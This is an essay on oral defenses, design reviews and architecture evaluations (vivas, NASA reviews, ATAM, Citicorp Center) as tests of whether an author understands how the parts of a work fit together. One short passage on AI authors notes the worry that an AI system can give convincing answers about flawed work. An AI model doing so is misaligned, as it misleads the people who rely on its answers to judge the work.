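# Oral defenses and design reviews as tests of whether an author understands the whole work

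## What oral defenses and design reviews are meant to test

In an oral defense, which British universities call a viva, examiners read a thesis and then question its author in person. Engineering has a similar practice, the design review, in which designers present their design to reviewers at a scheduled point in a project and answer questions about it. Many companies and public bodies also have an architecture review board, a standing group that questions teams about a system's overall structure before approving it. In all three, the questioners hope to learn, among other things, whether the many parts of a work fit together.

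### A fault between the parts

A global flaw is a fault in how the parts of a work combine, though each part may look sound alone. A small order system can illustrate one.

An online shop runs an order program and a payment program. The order program sends the payment program a message to charge a customer $40. Because networks sometimes drop messages, the order program resends the message until it receives an acknowledgment. The payment program charges the customer and sends an acknowledgment each time it receives a message. Suppose the payment program charges the $40 but its acknowledgment gets lost. The order program receives nothing, just as it would if its own message had been lost, so it resends the message and the customer pays $80 for a $40 order. If the network loses *n* acknowledgments in a row before one gets through, the customer pays *n* + 1 times.

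The shop would lose orders without resending, so someone who reviewed only the order program would approve of it. The payment program charges once per message, which would look right to someone who reviewed only that program. But this is correct only as long as each order produces one message. Once someone notices the problem, a few lines of code can fix it. The usual fix is to number the orders and have the payment program acknowledge, but not charge, any number it has already charged.

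A reviewer could bring that about by asking, "What happens if the acknowledgment is lost?" To answer, the designer has to start in the order program, which resends the message, and then follow the second copy into the payment program, which makes a second charge. This is a question about fit, meaning one the author can answer only by bringing two or more parts of the work together. "How long does the order program wait before resending?" is not a question about fit, because the designer can answer it from one program alone. Even a question about fit can fail if the designer stops halfway. "It resends, so no order goes missing" is true, but a reviewer who accepts that answer will miss the flaw. The reviewer also has to ask what the payment program does with the second copy.

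### Three institutions

The thesis defense is by far the oldest of the three. Elmgren, Lindberg-Sand and Sonesson (2024), in *Evaluation Practices of Doctoral Examination Committees*, trace it to the disputations of medieval universities, where a respondent defended claims, typically someone else's, against an opponent who tried to prove the respondent wrong. Candidates now defend their own thesis, which the examiners read beforehand. In Britain the defense, or viva, is private. Stephenson and Jackson (2025), in *Suggestions on the future of the UK Viva*, describe the typical panel as one examiner from the candidate's university, one from outside and a chair, with only the examiners deciding the outcome. The University of Sheffield, in *The oral examination (viva voce)*, requires each examiner to write a preliminary report independently and expects them to share the reports shortly before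 the meeting. The University of Melbourne, in *Understanding the viva examination*, makes the viva compulsory for doctoral candidates who started in 2025 or later; two external examiners question the candidate for one to two hours, mainly about concerns they have already identified. The University of Edinburgh, in *Examiner recommendations*, lists ten possible outcomes, from the award of the doctorate through minor corrections, resubmission and lower degrees to failure.

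Sweden holds its defenses in public. An opponent from another university leads the discussion in front of colleagues, family and friends, and anyone in the audience may ask a question. A committee of three or five then withdraws to decide. Under Örebro University's *Information for faculty examiners* (2008), the committee votes on whether the presentation and defense, as well as the thesis, reach a satisfactory scholarly standard. Swedish candidates publish the thesis before they defend it, so the committee can pass or fail it but cannot ask for revisions. Elmgren and colleagues report that failure on the day is extremely rare. They also report that examiners opposed to public defenses, many of them used to the closed British form, complain that the ceremony gets in the way of examining important details. That would matter for a fault like the double charge, which depends on a detail.

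Engineering projects hold a series of design reviews, and the two main ones are the preliminary and the critical. Under *NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's systems engineering rules, the preliminary design review is meant to show that an early design meets its requirements at acceptable risk, so that detailed design can begin. The critical design review is meant to show that the detailed design is mature enough to build, assemble and test. Chao (2003), in *A Study of Technical Engineering Peer Reviews at NASA*, places the first before engineers prepare formal drawings and the second before any design freeze or significant fabrication, when changes are still fairly cheap. Board members study the material in advance, and after the presentation they draft a report with requests for action. Both reviews explicitly cover interfaces. For the preliminary review, the team defines the interfaces with outside systems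 and between internal elements, and by the critical review, the documents that control those interfaces must be good enough to build from. NASA also expects the planned reviews of lower-level parts to take place before the system-level review. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's university for procurement staff, likewise includes both reviews among those a defense program manager must hold unless the program obtains a waiver.

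An architecture review board differs from these mainly because it is permanent. Its members review one project after another, so they can also consider how each new system will fit with the existing ones. Under its *Terms of Reference*, the University of British Columbia's board meets monthly, receives reading material beforehand and decides by majority vote. These boards' powers vary. In Microsoft's *Architecture Review Boards*, a former technology chief of the company's internal IT group recalls a board that met for half a day each month, reviewed two or three projects at most, and could stop a project, which it did once. Under the 2009 *Technical Review Board Charter* of CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, project teams briefed a board whose members then voted on whether the project complied with the agency's standards. CMS now presents the same board largely as a source of technical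 help. Teams request a consultation, and the board replies with a letter of advice.

*Architecture and Production Readiness Reviews in Practice* (Cusick, 2013) gives an insider's description of a comparable review at a division of the information company Wolters Kluwer. Reviewers read the architect's document in advance, then the architect walks them through it and they ask questions, mostly from a checklist. The checklist includes whether the design has "conceptual integrity" and whether it handles every possible state or behavior. The designer of the order system could answer yes to both in good faith, so the review depends heavily on the questions that reviewers add themselves. One way to produce such questions is architecture evaluation, a structured review that tests a software design against concrete scenarios.

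### Official purposes

Sheffield gives four purposes for the viva. The examiners should assure themselves that the thesis is the candidate's own work. The candidate should have a chance to defend it aloud, clarify issues the examiners have identified and discuss it in its wider context. The candidate should also show a firm understanding of the field, and the examiners should make sure that this knowledge and understanding reach the standard of the degree. Melbourne also lists clarifying issues and confirming authorship, including the candidate's own share of any collaborative research. It adds that the examiners should use the meeting to agree on an outcome.

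The purposes that both universities list for the meeting mostly concern the candidate, and neither list includes finding faults that the examiners missed when they read the thesis. The meeting may still reveal such faults, since clarifying one issue can uncover another, and Melbourne does assess the candidate's ability to produce a "cohesive" piece of research. Similarly, among Sweden's national outcomes for the degree, Elmgren and colleagues count nine that describe the candidate's competence and only one that concerns the quality of the thesis. They find no consensus in the research literature on what a defense is for. The motives they collect include checking authenticity and understanding, settling borderline cases and providing a rite of passage.

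Engineering rules, by contrast, focus more on the design than on its designers' understanding. NASA lists seven purposes for a technical review, including validating the proposed design solutions, identifying technical weaknesses and judging whether the project is ready for its next step. None of the seven concerns what the designers know. The closest requirement is a criterion for passing both the preliminary and the critical review, that the risks are "understood".

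A thesis made up of research articles raises both concerns. In many sciences, candidates now submit a set of articles, some already published, with an introduction that ties them together. Peer reviewers have approved the published articles, but only separately. Elmgren and colleagues report that some examiners find such theses harder to judge, because the articles may not cohere and because co-authored papers leave the candidate's contribution uncertain. Researchers have suggested an oral examination to clarify the candidate's contribution, but it may not help with incoherence, which is a property of the thesis.

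### The author and the work

Questioning might therefore reveal whether the author understands the whole work and whether the whole work is sound. Either can be true without the other, and the order system provides an example of each combination.

| | The work is sound | The work has a global flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **The author understands the whole** | The designer explains that a repeated message does no harm because the payment program checks order numbers, and it does check them. | The designer follows the second message through both programs and says, correctly, that the customer would pay twice. |
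| **The author does not understand the whole** | The designer reused a payment program that checks order numbers, and cannot say why a repeated message does no harm. | The designer says that resending makes the system safe, and customers pay twice. |

The mixed cases occur in ordinary engineering work. Engineers reuse good components that they have never studied, and they ship designs with faults they know about. The table is awkward for an examiner to use because designers in different cells can give the same answer. A designer with a sound system would say "The payment program ignores repeats," and so would a designer who had only assumed that it does. To tell the two apart, somebody has to look at the payment program or test it.

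University rules allow for cases where the thesis is stronger than the oral defense, or the reverse. Edinburgh's examiners can require another oral examination with little or no further work on the thesis, or more work on the thesis without another oral. According to the University of Leeds's *Understand viva outcomes*, examiners decide whether a revised thesis needs a second viva. They can pass the candidate without one, but they must hold one before failing the candidate or recommending a lower degree.

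### AI authors and the competing views

AI systems now write papers, programs and plans that are too long or too hard for the people who rely on them to check in full. Those people still have to judge the work, but the AI that produced it will at least answer their questions, as a doctoral candidate would.

People disagree about how much the answers given in defenses and reviews are worth, even when the author is human. Some think a document leaves out much of what its author knows, and that examiners can learn the rest only by asking. Practitioners of architecture evaluation rely on choosing the right questions, especially ones based on concrete scenarios. Others counter that careful readers find the flaws beforehand and that the meeting seldom changes the verdict. Still others accept a good answer as evidence, but more about the speaker than about the work. For AI authors, the hopeful view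 is that a judge can question them for longer and more searchingly than any human candidate would tolerate, and can check the answers against one another and against the work. The opposing view is that an AI system can produce a convincing answer about a flawed work as easily as about a sound one.

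## The case that an author can be asked what the document does not say

People who value defenses and reviews tend to believe that an author knows things about a work that even a careful reader will not find in it. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made a full argument for this belief in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He wrote about programs, but much of his argument would also apply to a thesis or a bridge design.

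### Naur's argument

Naur thought the most important thing programmers produce is their own knowledge of how a program deals with some activity in the world. He called this knowledge a theory and regarded the program text and its documentation as secondary. He was using the term as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle did, so having a theory includes being able to do a thing well and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

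He named three areas in which programmers know more than their documents record. They can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, and where the program handles any relevant piece of the world. They can say why each part is as it is. When someone asks for a change, they can see which existing facility the request resembles, and therefore where the change belongs.

Naur thought programmers could not write all this down, because so much of it depends on recognizing similarities. Someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics knows more than that force equals mass times acceleration. They can also see that the law covers both a pendulum and a planet, and recognize new cases. Naur held that nobody can reduce this recognition to rules, just as nobody can list the criteria by which they recognize a face or a tune. Justifications have a similar limit. A designer can write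 down the design rule they followed, but they first had to judge that the rule was relevant, and Naur thought such judgments always rest ultimately on the designer's direct knowledge.

His main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written a good compiler for one programming language. Group B needed a compiler for a modest extension of that language, on a different computer, so it started from A's. Group A supplied the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. It also reviewed B's proposals for adding the extensions. In several major cases B had ignored the compiler's existing facilities and designed patches that would have destroyed its power and simplicity. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers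 later took over B's compiler without A's guidance. After about ten years, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible but that additions of many kinds had made it ineffective.

This example supports only limited conclusions. The documentation discussed the neglected facilities at length, so at least some of the knowledge was on paper, and group B, who were motivated specialists, still failed to use it. Perhaps nobody could have written the rest down, as Naur believed, or perhaps B couldn't tell which pages mattered. The difference matters little to a reviewer, because either way group A could quickly supply what B had not found by reading. A bigger limitation is that A's compiler was good and A understood it, so we can't draw conclusions from this example about an author whose theory is wrong.

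Questioning an author can be useful without conveying the whole theory. If no document can hold the theory, as Naur claimed, an hour of conversation can't either. But he also said that a person who has the theory can present it in many different ways in response to questions. A writer has to guess in advance which presentations readers will want, whereas a questioner can ask for the one that is missing.

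Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that conceptual integrity is the most important consideration in system design. He meant that a system should follow one consistent set of design ideas and leave out even good features that do not fit. He thought this required the design to come from one mind, or from a few minds in close agreement. If Brooks is right, a well-designed system should have somebody who can answer questions that involve several of its parts. It would then be a bad sign if every such question in a review had to go to a different specialist, even if each specialist answered well.

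### From a question to a check

The order system from the previous section shows how such questioning is supposed to work. Suppose the shop has fixed the double charge by numbering its orders. A reviewer asks, "What if the shop starts sending large orders in two parcels and charging for each parcel as it leaves? What would you have to change?" The question is about how the two programs fit together, because each charge begins in one and ends in the other. The documents contain no answer, because nobody had considered splitting an order into parcels.

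The designer therefore has to answer from their own model of the system. They might say, "Only the order program. It would send one message per parcel." This sounds reasonable, so the reviewer needs to ask about a consequence: "And what does the payment program do with the second message?" The second message has the same order number as the first, so the payment program acknowledges it and charges nothing. If a $40 order ships as a $25 parcel and a $15 parcel, the shop collects only $25. A designer who understood the original fix better would have said at once that order numbers work only while each order has exactly one charge, and that the shop should number the charges instead.

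The designer may have misremembered, so someone still has to check the answer against the payment program. If the program actually compares the order number and the amount together, it will charge for the $15 parcel correctly but miss the second charge whenever two parcels cost the same.

This is hard for the reviewer, who has to think of the parcels and then notice that "only the order program" needs a follow-up question.

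### What explaining does to the author

Having to explain may also show authors the gaps in their own knowledge. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overrate how well they understand how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarizes their procedure. Participants learned a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated their understanding of 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their scores fell. People overestimated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers have found the illusion in experts too.

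One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact. A designer who reuses a payment program could easily mistake knowing which messages to send it for knowing what it does with them.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, replicated the drop in ratings, but their results make the drop harder to interpret. In their second experiment, some participants explained how a device works, while a control group copied out a description of a bedroom. Everyone rated six devices before and after the task.

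| | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|
| The device that participants explained | 3.47 | 3.11 |
| The five devices that the same participants did not explain | 3.47 | 3.03 |
| All six devices, in the control group | 3.56 | 3.37 |

People who had explained nothing showed about half the drop in ratings seen for the explained device. People who explained one device lowered their ratings of the others at least as much. In a third experiment, this carried over to very different subjects, so explaining a speedometer could make people less sure how snow forms.

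People lost as much confidence in things they were never asked to explain, which is odd if explaining works by exposing specific gaps. A general loss of confidence would fit the results at least as well. So a designer's hesitation after a hard question doesn't necessarily point to a particular hole in the design. The participants were also rating everyday objects and events, not things they had made. An author should know far more about their own work, though they may also be more confident about it.

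### What examiners ask

Vernon Trafford and Shosh Leshem studied the questions that examiners ask in vivas and argued in *Starting at the End to Undertake Doctoral Research* (2002) that many of them are predictable. Examiners often ask why the candidate chose a particular research design, why the methods suited it, and what the conclusions add. To answer most of these questions, the candidate has to explain how the aims, method and conclusions fit together. But a candidate who can predict a question can rehearse the answer, so these questions lack the surprise that made the one about parcels useful.

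For *A study of the PhD examination* (2018), Gillian Houston observed ten vivas at six British universities and drew on interviews with 43 people, including candidates, supervisors and examiners. Houston recalled in *Dr Gillian Houston on doctoral examination — Part 1* that science examiners tended to go to exact pages. They might turn to a complicated statistical table and ask whether the method suited the findings, whether the candidate had interpreted the data correctly, and whether another method would have been better. Examiners in the arts, humanities and social sciences looked more broadly at the thesis and its outcomes. They often asked about the choice of methodology, and thought well of candidates who had tried several methods before choosing the one that best answered their research question.

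Both styles can test how the parts of the work connect. A science examiner may start from one table and end up asking whether the conclusion follows from it, while a humanities examiner may start from the research question and end up asking whether the method could have answered it. The page-by-page style is better for finding faults because the examiner has the text open and can immediately compare it with the answer.

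Houston's observations also support Naur's view that authors know more than they write. Science examiners found that candidates knew far more than they had put in the thesis. When examiners thought a passage was not analytical enough and asked the candidate to go further, the candidate always had more detail to give, and had sometimes left it out for lack of space. Houston sees this as making the viva fairer to candidates. Later readers, who will have only the thesis, benefit less unless the examiners make the candidate add the missing analysis.

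In *Dr Gillian Houston on doctoral examination — Part 2*, Houston lists coherence, including the structure of the thesis, among the things examiners look for, and says they can assess some attributes only in the viva. One examiner told her they would be uncomfortable asking the hardest questions in front of an audience, and thought this would be worst for the best candidates. If many examiners feel this way, those at public defenses like Sweden's may not ask some of the questions that the case for questioning depends on.

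The viva changed the outcome for three of Houston's ten candidates. The ten may have been stronger than average, because some supervisors refused to let her observe candidates they were worried about. A question about fit would have been most likely to expose a serious problem in those candidates' vivas.

### The Citicorp Center

Engineering teachers often tell the story of a student whose question led to the discovery of a dangerous weakness in the Citicorp Center, a 59-story New York skyscraper that opened in 1977. The building stands on four columns, which are at the middle of each side instead of at the corners because a church occupied one corner of the site. Large V-shaped braces carry the wind loads to the columns.

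*The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) relies heavily on interviews with the tower's structural engineer, William LeMessurier. In this account, a student called LeMessurier in June 1978 and said his professor thought the columns were in the wrong place. LeMessurier replied that the professor didn't understand the problem, and explained that the columns were in the best position to resist quartering winds, which blow diagonally and push on two sides of a building at once. Later that day he decided the subject would interest his own students and calculated how the braces would perform in such winds. The city's building code required calculations only for winds that hit a side squarely. He found that a diagonal wind would increase the strain in half of the braces by 40 percent.

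The braces could normally have withstood this. But a few weeks earlier LeMessurier had learned that his New York office had let the steel contractor bolt the joints in the braces instead of welding them. Bolts were a normal choice, but they made the 40 percent increase matter much more. The wind pulls a joint apart while the building's weight presses it together, and the bolts have to hold the difference. Suppose the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, so the bolts hold 25. A diagonal wind raises the pull to 140 while the weight stays the same, so the bolts have to hold 65. That is an increase of 160 percent, the figure Morgenstern gives for the tower. The New York team had also classified the braces in a way that exempted them from a standard safety factor. LeMessurier concluded that a storm as strong as one expected every 16 years could bring the tower down if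 a power cut disabled the machine that steadied it. Welders secretly reinforced the joints at night.

On this account the tower had a global flaw. The braces met the code and the bolts were a reasonable substitute for welds, but together they were dangerous in a diagonal wind. LeMessurier confidently defended the design in conversation with the student, and found the problem only when he went back to the numbers on his own.

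It is unclear who asked the question. Diane Hartley was a Princeton student writing a thesis about the tower, and LeMessurier's New York office had sent her plans and calculations. According to Holland's *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse* (2025), she calculated that diagonal winds would produce 42 percent more stress and asked the office about it. A junior engineer there assured her that the building was safe and its design "more efficient," according to the Online Ethics Center's *William LeMessurier*. She deferred to him and quoted him in her thesis, next to calculations that contradicted him. Her adviser noticed the inconsistency.

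The other candidate is Lee DeCarolis, then a first-year architecture student in New Jersey. DeCarolis recalls in his *Citicorp Building* that LeMessurier had to go to a meeting and then called him back, which matches Morgenstern's version. DeCarolis passed on his professor's doubts about the columns, but he knew nothing about quartering winds and did not tell LeMessurier that anything was wrong. LeMessurier's own recollections don't settle the matter. In the version told on the radio program 99% Invisible, the student asked about quartering winds directly. LeMessurier also once told a coworker that he had never spoken with the student.

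Hartley asked a much better question, which connected the wind's direction to the braces, and she had numbers to go with it. But she accepted a reassuring answer, and nobody knows whether the engineer told LeMessurier about her concern. If DeCarolis's call was the one that mattered, a mistaken objection to the columns did more good than Hartley's correct calculation because it happened to send LeMessurier back to his own work.

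Engineers at NIST, the US standards agency, have since questioned whether diagonal winds were a danger at all. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) analyzed a similar building using detailed wind-tunnel measurements. They found that diagonal winds put about a quarter less demand on the braces than winds that hit a side squarely. NIST's *Blown Away* explains that when such a wind hits, swirls of air coming off the building rock it from side to side, and this rocking can be more severe than the direct push.

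The 40 and 42 percent figures both look like they come from simple geometry. A wind at 45 degrees is equivalent to two winds at right angles, each with 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of the full force. In braces where the two effects add up, the total is √2, or about 141 percent, and in the others they cancel. Holland reports that LeMessurier found zero wind stress in the other half of the braces. This calculation assumes that the wind is steady and both effects are at full strength at once, but in reality the two loads fluctuate and do not peak together. Duthinh argues in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* that LeMessurier relied on an even more pessimistic version, which added two full face winds together, doubling the force in some braces.

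The reanalysis also has limits. Park and colleagues did not have the tower's complete blueprints or its original wind-tunnel data, and they modeled a building in open terrain, without the surrounding Manhattan buildings. Duthinh later obtained results from the original tests, which included those buildings, and they also showed that face winds produced the larger overturning forces. But NIST's conclusion that the brace repairs were unnecessary holds only if the tower was already safe in face winds. If the New York team left out a safety factor, as Morgenstern reports, the bolts may have been too weak for those winds as well. Duthinh calls the doubling the major reason for the repairs, but not the only one.

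The call, whoever made it, led LeMessurier to discover that he had not known how his braces would behave in a diagonal wind, or that his office had chosen the bolts without considering one. It is less certain that he discovered a flaw in the tower. The confident answer he gave about diagonal winds on the telephone may have been closer to the truth than the calculation that alarmed him.

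## How architecture reviews question designers with scenarios

LeMessurier checked his braces against diagonal winds because a student happened to phone him. Software engineers have tried to make good questions depend less on luck. In an architecture evaluation, the people who will use, run and change a system describe scenarios, which are specific things that might happen to it, and the architect explains how the design would respond.

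A well-known scenario-based review is the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), from the Software Engineering Institute, a research center at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Defense Department. Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000), in *ATAM*, present it as a way to find risky decisions while a design is still fairly cheap to change. They do not expect it to predict exactly how fast or reliable the finished system will be.

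ATAM concentrates on "quality attributes" such as performance, security, availability (the share of time the system is working) and modifiability (how easily engineers can change it). Harrison and Avgeriou (2012), in *Pattern-Based Architecture Reviews*, point out that these attributes belong to the system as a whole. For example, the time a customer waits depends on every program that handles the request. Questions about quality attributes are therefore often questions about how the parts fit together. This is the main reason to expect ATAM to find global flaws.

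### Choosing the scenarios

An evaluation opens with three presentations. The leader of the evaluation team explains the method, the project manager explains the business goals, and the architect presents the design and explains how it serves those goals. The architect then names the main approaches in the design, such as keeping a spare server, and the evaluators list them but don't analyze them yet.

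Business goals are usually too vague to test a design against. Kazman and colleagues give the example of a requirement that an architecture be "modifiable and robust", which no design could clearly fail. So the evaluators work with the architect and a few others to build a utility tree. This outline starts from the system's overall usefulness and branches into quality attributes, then narrower concerns, and finally scenarios. One branch might run from availability to hardware failures to "if the power fails at the first site, traffic moves to the second within three seconds". The group rates each scenario's importance and expected difficulty as high, medium or low. In one example, the group first named security and modifiability as the main concerns, then discovered while building the tree that performance and availability mattered too.

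Later a larger group, which can include users, testers, maintainers and administrators, proposes more scenarios. ATAM uses three types, which the order system from the earlier sections can illustrate. A use case scenario describes normal operation, for example that a customer pays only once even if the network loses an acknowledgment. A growth scenario describes an expected change, such as the shop starting to send large orders in two parcels and charging for each. An exploratory scenario describes an extreme change meant to show where the design breaks, such as a hundred times as many orders.

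The question about parcels was hard for a lone reviewer to think of, but a warehouse manager might suggest it within minutes, because splitting orders is a warehouse problem. I think the strongest point in the method's favor is that it gets questions from people who know things about the system's future that the architect and reviewers don't.

The group then votes on which scenarios to analyze. Each person gets votes equal to 30 percent of the number of scenarios, rounded up, so 18 scenarios would give everyone six votes to spread out or put on a single scenario. The evaluators compare the winning scenarios with those at the top of the utility tree. If the two lists disagree, the architects may have neglected something that everyone else cares about, which Kazman and colleagues count as a possible serious risk.

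Voting can also exclude important scenarios, because a team may analyze only the top five and people vote for the ones that already worry them. Before anybody knew about the double charge, a lost acknowledgment might have looked like a minor network problem and received no votes.

### Tracing a scenario through the design

The architect traces each high-ranking scenario through the design, naming the components involved. Meanwhile, the evaluators ask questions, many from lists they have prepared for each quality attribute, and record what they learn under four headings.

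| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity point | A property of the design on which a quality attribute strongly depends | Confidentiality depends on the number of bits of encryption |
| Tradeoff point | A property on which two or more quality attributes strongly depend | More encryption improves security but slows the processing of messages |
| Risk | A decision that may cause trouble, including one that nobody has made yet | Nobody has set rules for where business logic goes, so teams may write the same function twice |
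| Non-risk | A good decision, recorded with the assumptions it relies on | A one-second deadline is reasonable if messages arrive once per second |

Recording non-risks would have helped the online shop. Numbering the orders was a good decision that relied on each order having exactly one charge. If an evaluator had written down that assumption, whoever later proposed charging by the parcel could have seen the problem at once.

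The evaluators do this analysis twice, first with the scenarios from the utility tree and then with those that the larger group voted for. The second pass tests the first, so they hope to learn little from it. If they learn something important, they revise the earlier steps. They usually spend one day with a small group and, several weeks later, two days with the larger group. On the last afternoon they present the risks. They may suggest remedies, but the method does not require any or end in a vote to approve the design.

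### A worked example

Kazman and colleagues illustrate ATAM with a battlefield control system that a contractor was building for army battalions. They changed some details to protect the client. The commander's computer holds the shared database, and up to 25 soldiers' computers send it their status and request information from it. All of them share one radio channel that carries 9,600 bits per second, and only one computer can transmit at a time.

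The contractor's first documents were too vague to analyze. The evaluators replied with questions, including how the system kept its data consistent when one component took over from another. The contractor wrote much better documents before the second meeting. The people at the evaluation said they cared most about modifiability and performance, and they admitted that availability was also very important only when the evaluators probed.

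In one scenario, the commander's computer failed. The evaluators asked how the system would detect the failure and how long a spare would take to become a working replacement. They learned that people would notice the failure by talking to one another, and that one designated soldier's computer, which kept a copy of the commander's data, would take over.

That answer is incomplete, though it sounds adequate, like the answer that the order program "resends, so no order goes missing". The design had no way to turn another soldier's computer into the next backup, so an enemy who destroyed two particular machines would disable the whole system. The enemy could also identify those two machines easily, because they exchanged messages in a pattern no other pair used.

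The obvious remedy is to let any soldier's computer become a backup. To see what this would require, the evaluators added up the data a backup would need to receive by radio.

| Data needed | Amount | Time on the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Mission plans | 280 kilobits | 29 seconds |
| Updates to the environmental database | 66 kilobits | 7 seconds |
| Orders already issued | 18 kilobits for each of 24 soldiers | 45 seconds |
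| Soldiers' locations and status | 12 kilobits for each of 24 soldiers | 30 seconds |
| Inventories | 42 kilobits for each of 24 soldiers | 105 seconds |
| **Total** | **2,074 kilobits** | **216 seconds** |

Nobody else could transmit during those 216 seconds. The requirements did not say how quickly a replacement had to be ready, so the evaluators applied the 300-second limit for starting up the system. The remedy meets that limit, but 216 seconds of radio silence seems long for a unit that has just lost its commander.

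Another remedy is to keep several backups fully up to date. They could take over faster, and the extra traffic would hide which machines mattered most. But each backup would have to acknowledge the commander's messages, which would take up time on the same slow radio channel. The number of backups is therefore a tradeoff point between availability and performance. An engineer who looked only at the backup scheme would want more backups and overlook the load they put on the radio.

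The same figures show how a scenario-based review could still miss a global flaw. If the army doubles the number of missions and the mission plans double in size, the total rises to 245 seconds, which is within the limit. If it instead raises the number of soldiers from 25 to 35, each additional soldier adds 7.5 seconds, and the total of 291 seconds is also within the limit. With both changes, the total is 320 seconds and the system fails. Evaluators who traced the two growth scenarios separately would pass both. They could easily calculate the combined total, but only if someone thought to combine the scenarios.

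The calculation also relies on message sizes that the evaluators obtained by questioning the project's own team. The method generally depends on what the team tells the evaluators. *A Case Study in Applying the ATAM*, which describes an evaluation in 2000 of the system that processes data from NASA's Earth-observing satellites, says an evaluation can proceed with poor documents, or none, if the architect can speak authoritatively about the design. The client must then understand that the evaluation will rest on what the architect says. If the battlefield system's architect had wrongly believed that the backup held a complete copy of the commander's data, the evaluators could have reached a wrong conclusion. Active design reviews depend less on the designers' answers because reviewers must use the documents to answer questions themselves.

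The method works better when architects recognize what they don't know. "We haven't made that decision yet" is a useful answer in an ATAM evaluation, because the evaluators can record the missing decision as a risk.

### What 18 evaluations found

The SEI later examined the results of its own evaluations. *Risk Themes Discovered Through Architecture Evaluations* (Bass, Nord and colleagues, 2006) analyzed 18 final reports dated from 2000 to 2005. Twelve of the systems were for the Defense Department, two for another government agency and four for companies. The evaluators had already grouped the individual risks in each report into broader "risk themes", 99 in all.

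Bass and colleagues classified 57 of the themes as risks of omission (the team had failed to do or decide something) and 25 as risks of commission (it had made a questionable decision). The other 17 fit neither category or were too ambiguous to classify. Two people who sorted the themes independently agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. Boeing applied the same rules to 28 themes from its own evaluations and counted 16 omissions and 11 commissions.

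These results appear to favor questioning over reading. A reader can only examine decisions that are on the page, while a scenario gives the architect a reason to notice one that is missing. In the battlefield system, asking about the loss of the commander's computer also revealed that nobody had set a time limit for replacing it.

But some of the imbalance comes from how the method works. ATAM counts unmade decisions as risks, and teams often use it early, when many decisions are still open. One category, "unrecognized needs", contains only omissions by definition, since it covers important matters that the developers failed to consider. It appeared in more than half of the evaluations.

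Many of the 99 themes, such as gaps in developers' training, missing tools and unstable requirements, were not global flaws. The category closest to global flaws is the one Bass and colleagues call "Big Picture", which covers problems that arise when a team lacks an overall view of the system. For example, teams considered applications and the infrastructure beneath them separately and paid too little attention to how they interacted. "Big Picture" was not among the four categories that appeared in more than half of the evaluations. Some themes in other categories, such as integration and performance, probably also concerned how parts fit together, but the SEI kept the themes themselves confidential, so outsiders can't count them.

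Bass and colleagues also looked for ways to predict which risks an evaluation would find. Systems in the same field, such as avionics, did not share a pattern of risks. A stated performance goal correlated only weakly with a performance risk (0.19), and they concluded that the two were unrelated, though eighteen systems are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Still, the results give reviewers no good reason to narrow their questions in advance by type of system.

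The 18 systems were not a random sample. Clients had to hire the SEI, and their systems had to be large or complex enough to justify the expense. Bass and colleagues acknowledge that clients may have come to them because a project already seemed to be in trouble or was pushing the limits of technology. The findings also depended on who the evaluators were. The teams often included performance experts, who tended to look for performance problems, and performance was one of the most common categories.

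The most important gap is that the researchers did not follow the projects to learn which of the 99 risks came true. The results therefore don't show how many were false alarms, or how many serious flaws the evaluators missed. Counting the missed flaws would require tracing problems discovered later back to the reviews that should have caught them, as researchers have done for spacecraft.

As a substitute, Bass and colleagues compared their categories with a published list of reasons why software projects fail. The two overlapped considerably. Bass and colleagues took this as a sign that ATAM has some predictive value, though they admit that the comparison is subjective. The list's author had also noted that many of the failed projects were known to be in trouble and had received many negative reviews, so finding a problem evidently did not always lead anyone to fix it.

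### The reviews at AT&T

AT&T probably ran the largest early program of architecture reviews, which continued at Lucent and Avaya after they became separate companies. Maranzano, Rozsypal and colleagues (2005) write in *Architecture reviews* that the program mainly aimed to find problems before they became expensive to fix and to give senior managers timely information for their decisions. AT&T drew its reviewers from outside the project. Cusick, who worked there, recalls that when a complex project ran into trouble, management called in a team from the company's central labs, which quickly worked out what was wrong.

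The best-known figures for the program come from two workshops that the SEI held in 1995 and 1996. *Recommended Best Industrial Practice for Software Architecture Evaluation* (Abowd, Bass and colleagues, 1997) reports that AT&T had carried out about 300 full reviews, all on projects that required at least 700 staff-days of work. A review took 70 staff-days on average. Over eight years, reported savings on the reviewed projects averaged 10 percent of project costs. At that rate, an average review would save 70 staff-days on a project of 700, just breaking even, and 700 staff-days on a project of 7,000.

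The managers of the reviewed projects estimated both the cost and the saving. To estimate a saving, a manager had to imagine how the project would have gone without the review, including when someone would have found each problem and how much it would then have cost to fix. Managers who had just spent 70 staff-days on a review may also have wanted to believe it was worthwhile. Abowd and colleagues fairly call the savings "perceived", and they report no comparison with similar projects that had no review. The 10 percent figure is therefore better evidence that managers liked the reviews than that the reviews saved that much.

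Some anecdotes from the workshops describe global flaws. One review showed that a system for electronic funds transfers could handle $50 billion a night, half the required amount. Another found that a retail system would be too slow at peak times however much hardware its owner bought. Participants also described a customer accounting system whose rewrite went ahead without an architecture review. The rewrite was supposed to take two years, but after seven years the developers had built the system three times and it was still too slow. These stories show that reviews can catch large problems early. But they come from people who conducted reviews, some for a living, and had little reason to collect cases where a review found nothing or approved a bad design.

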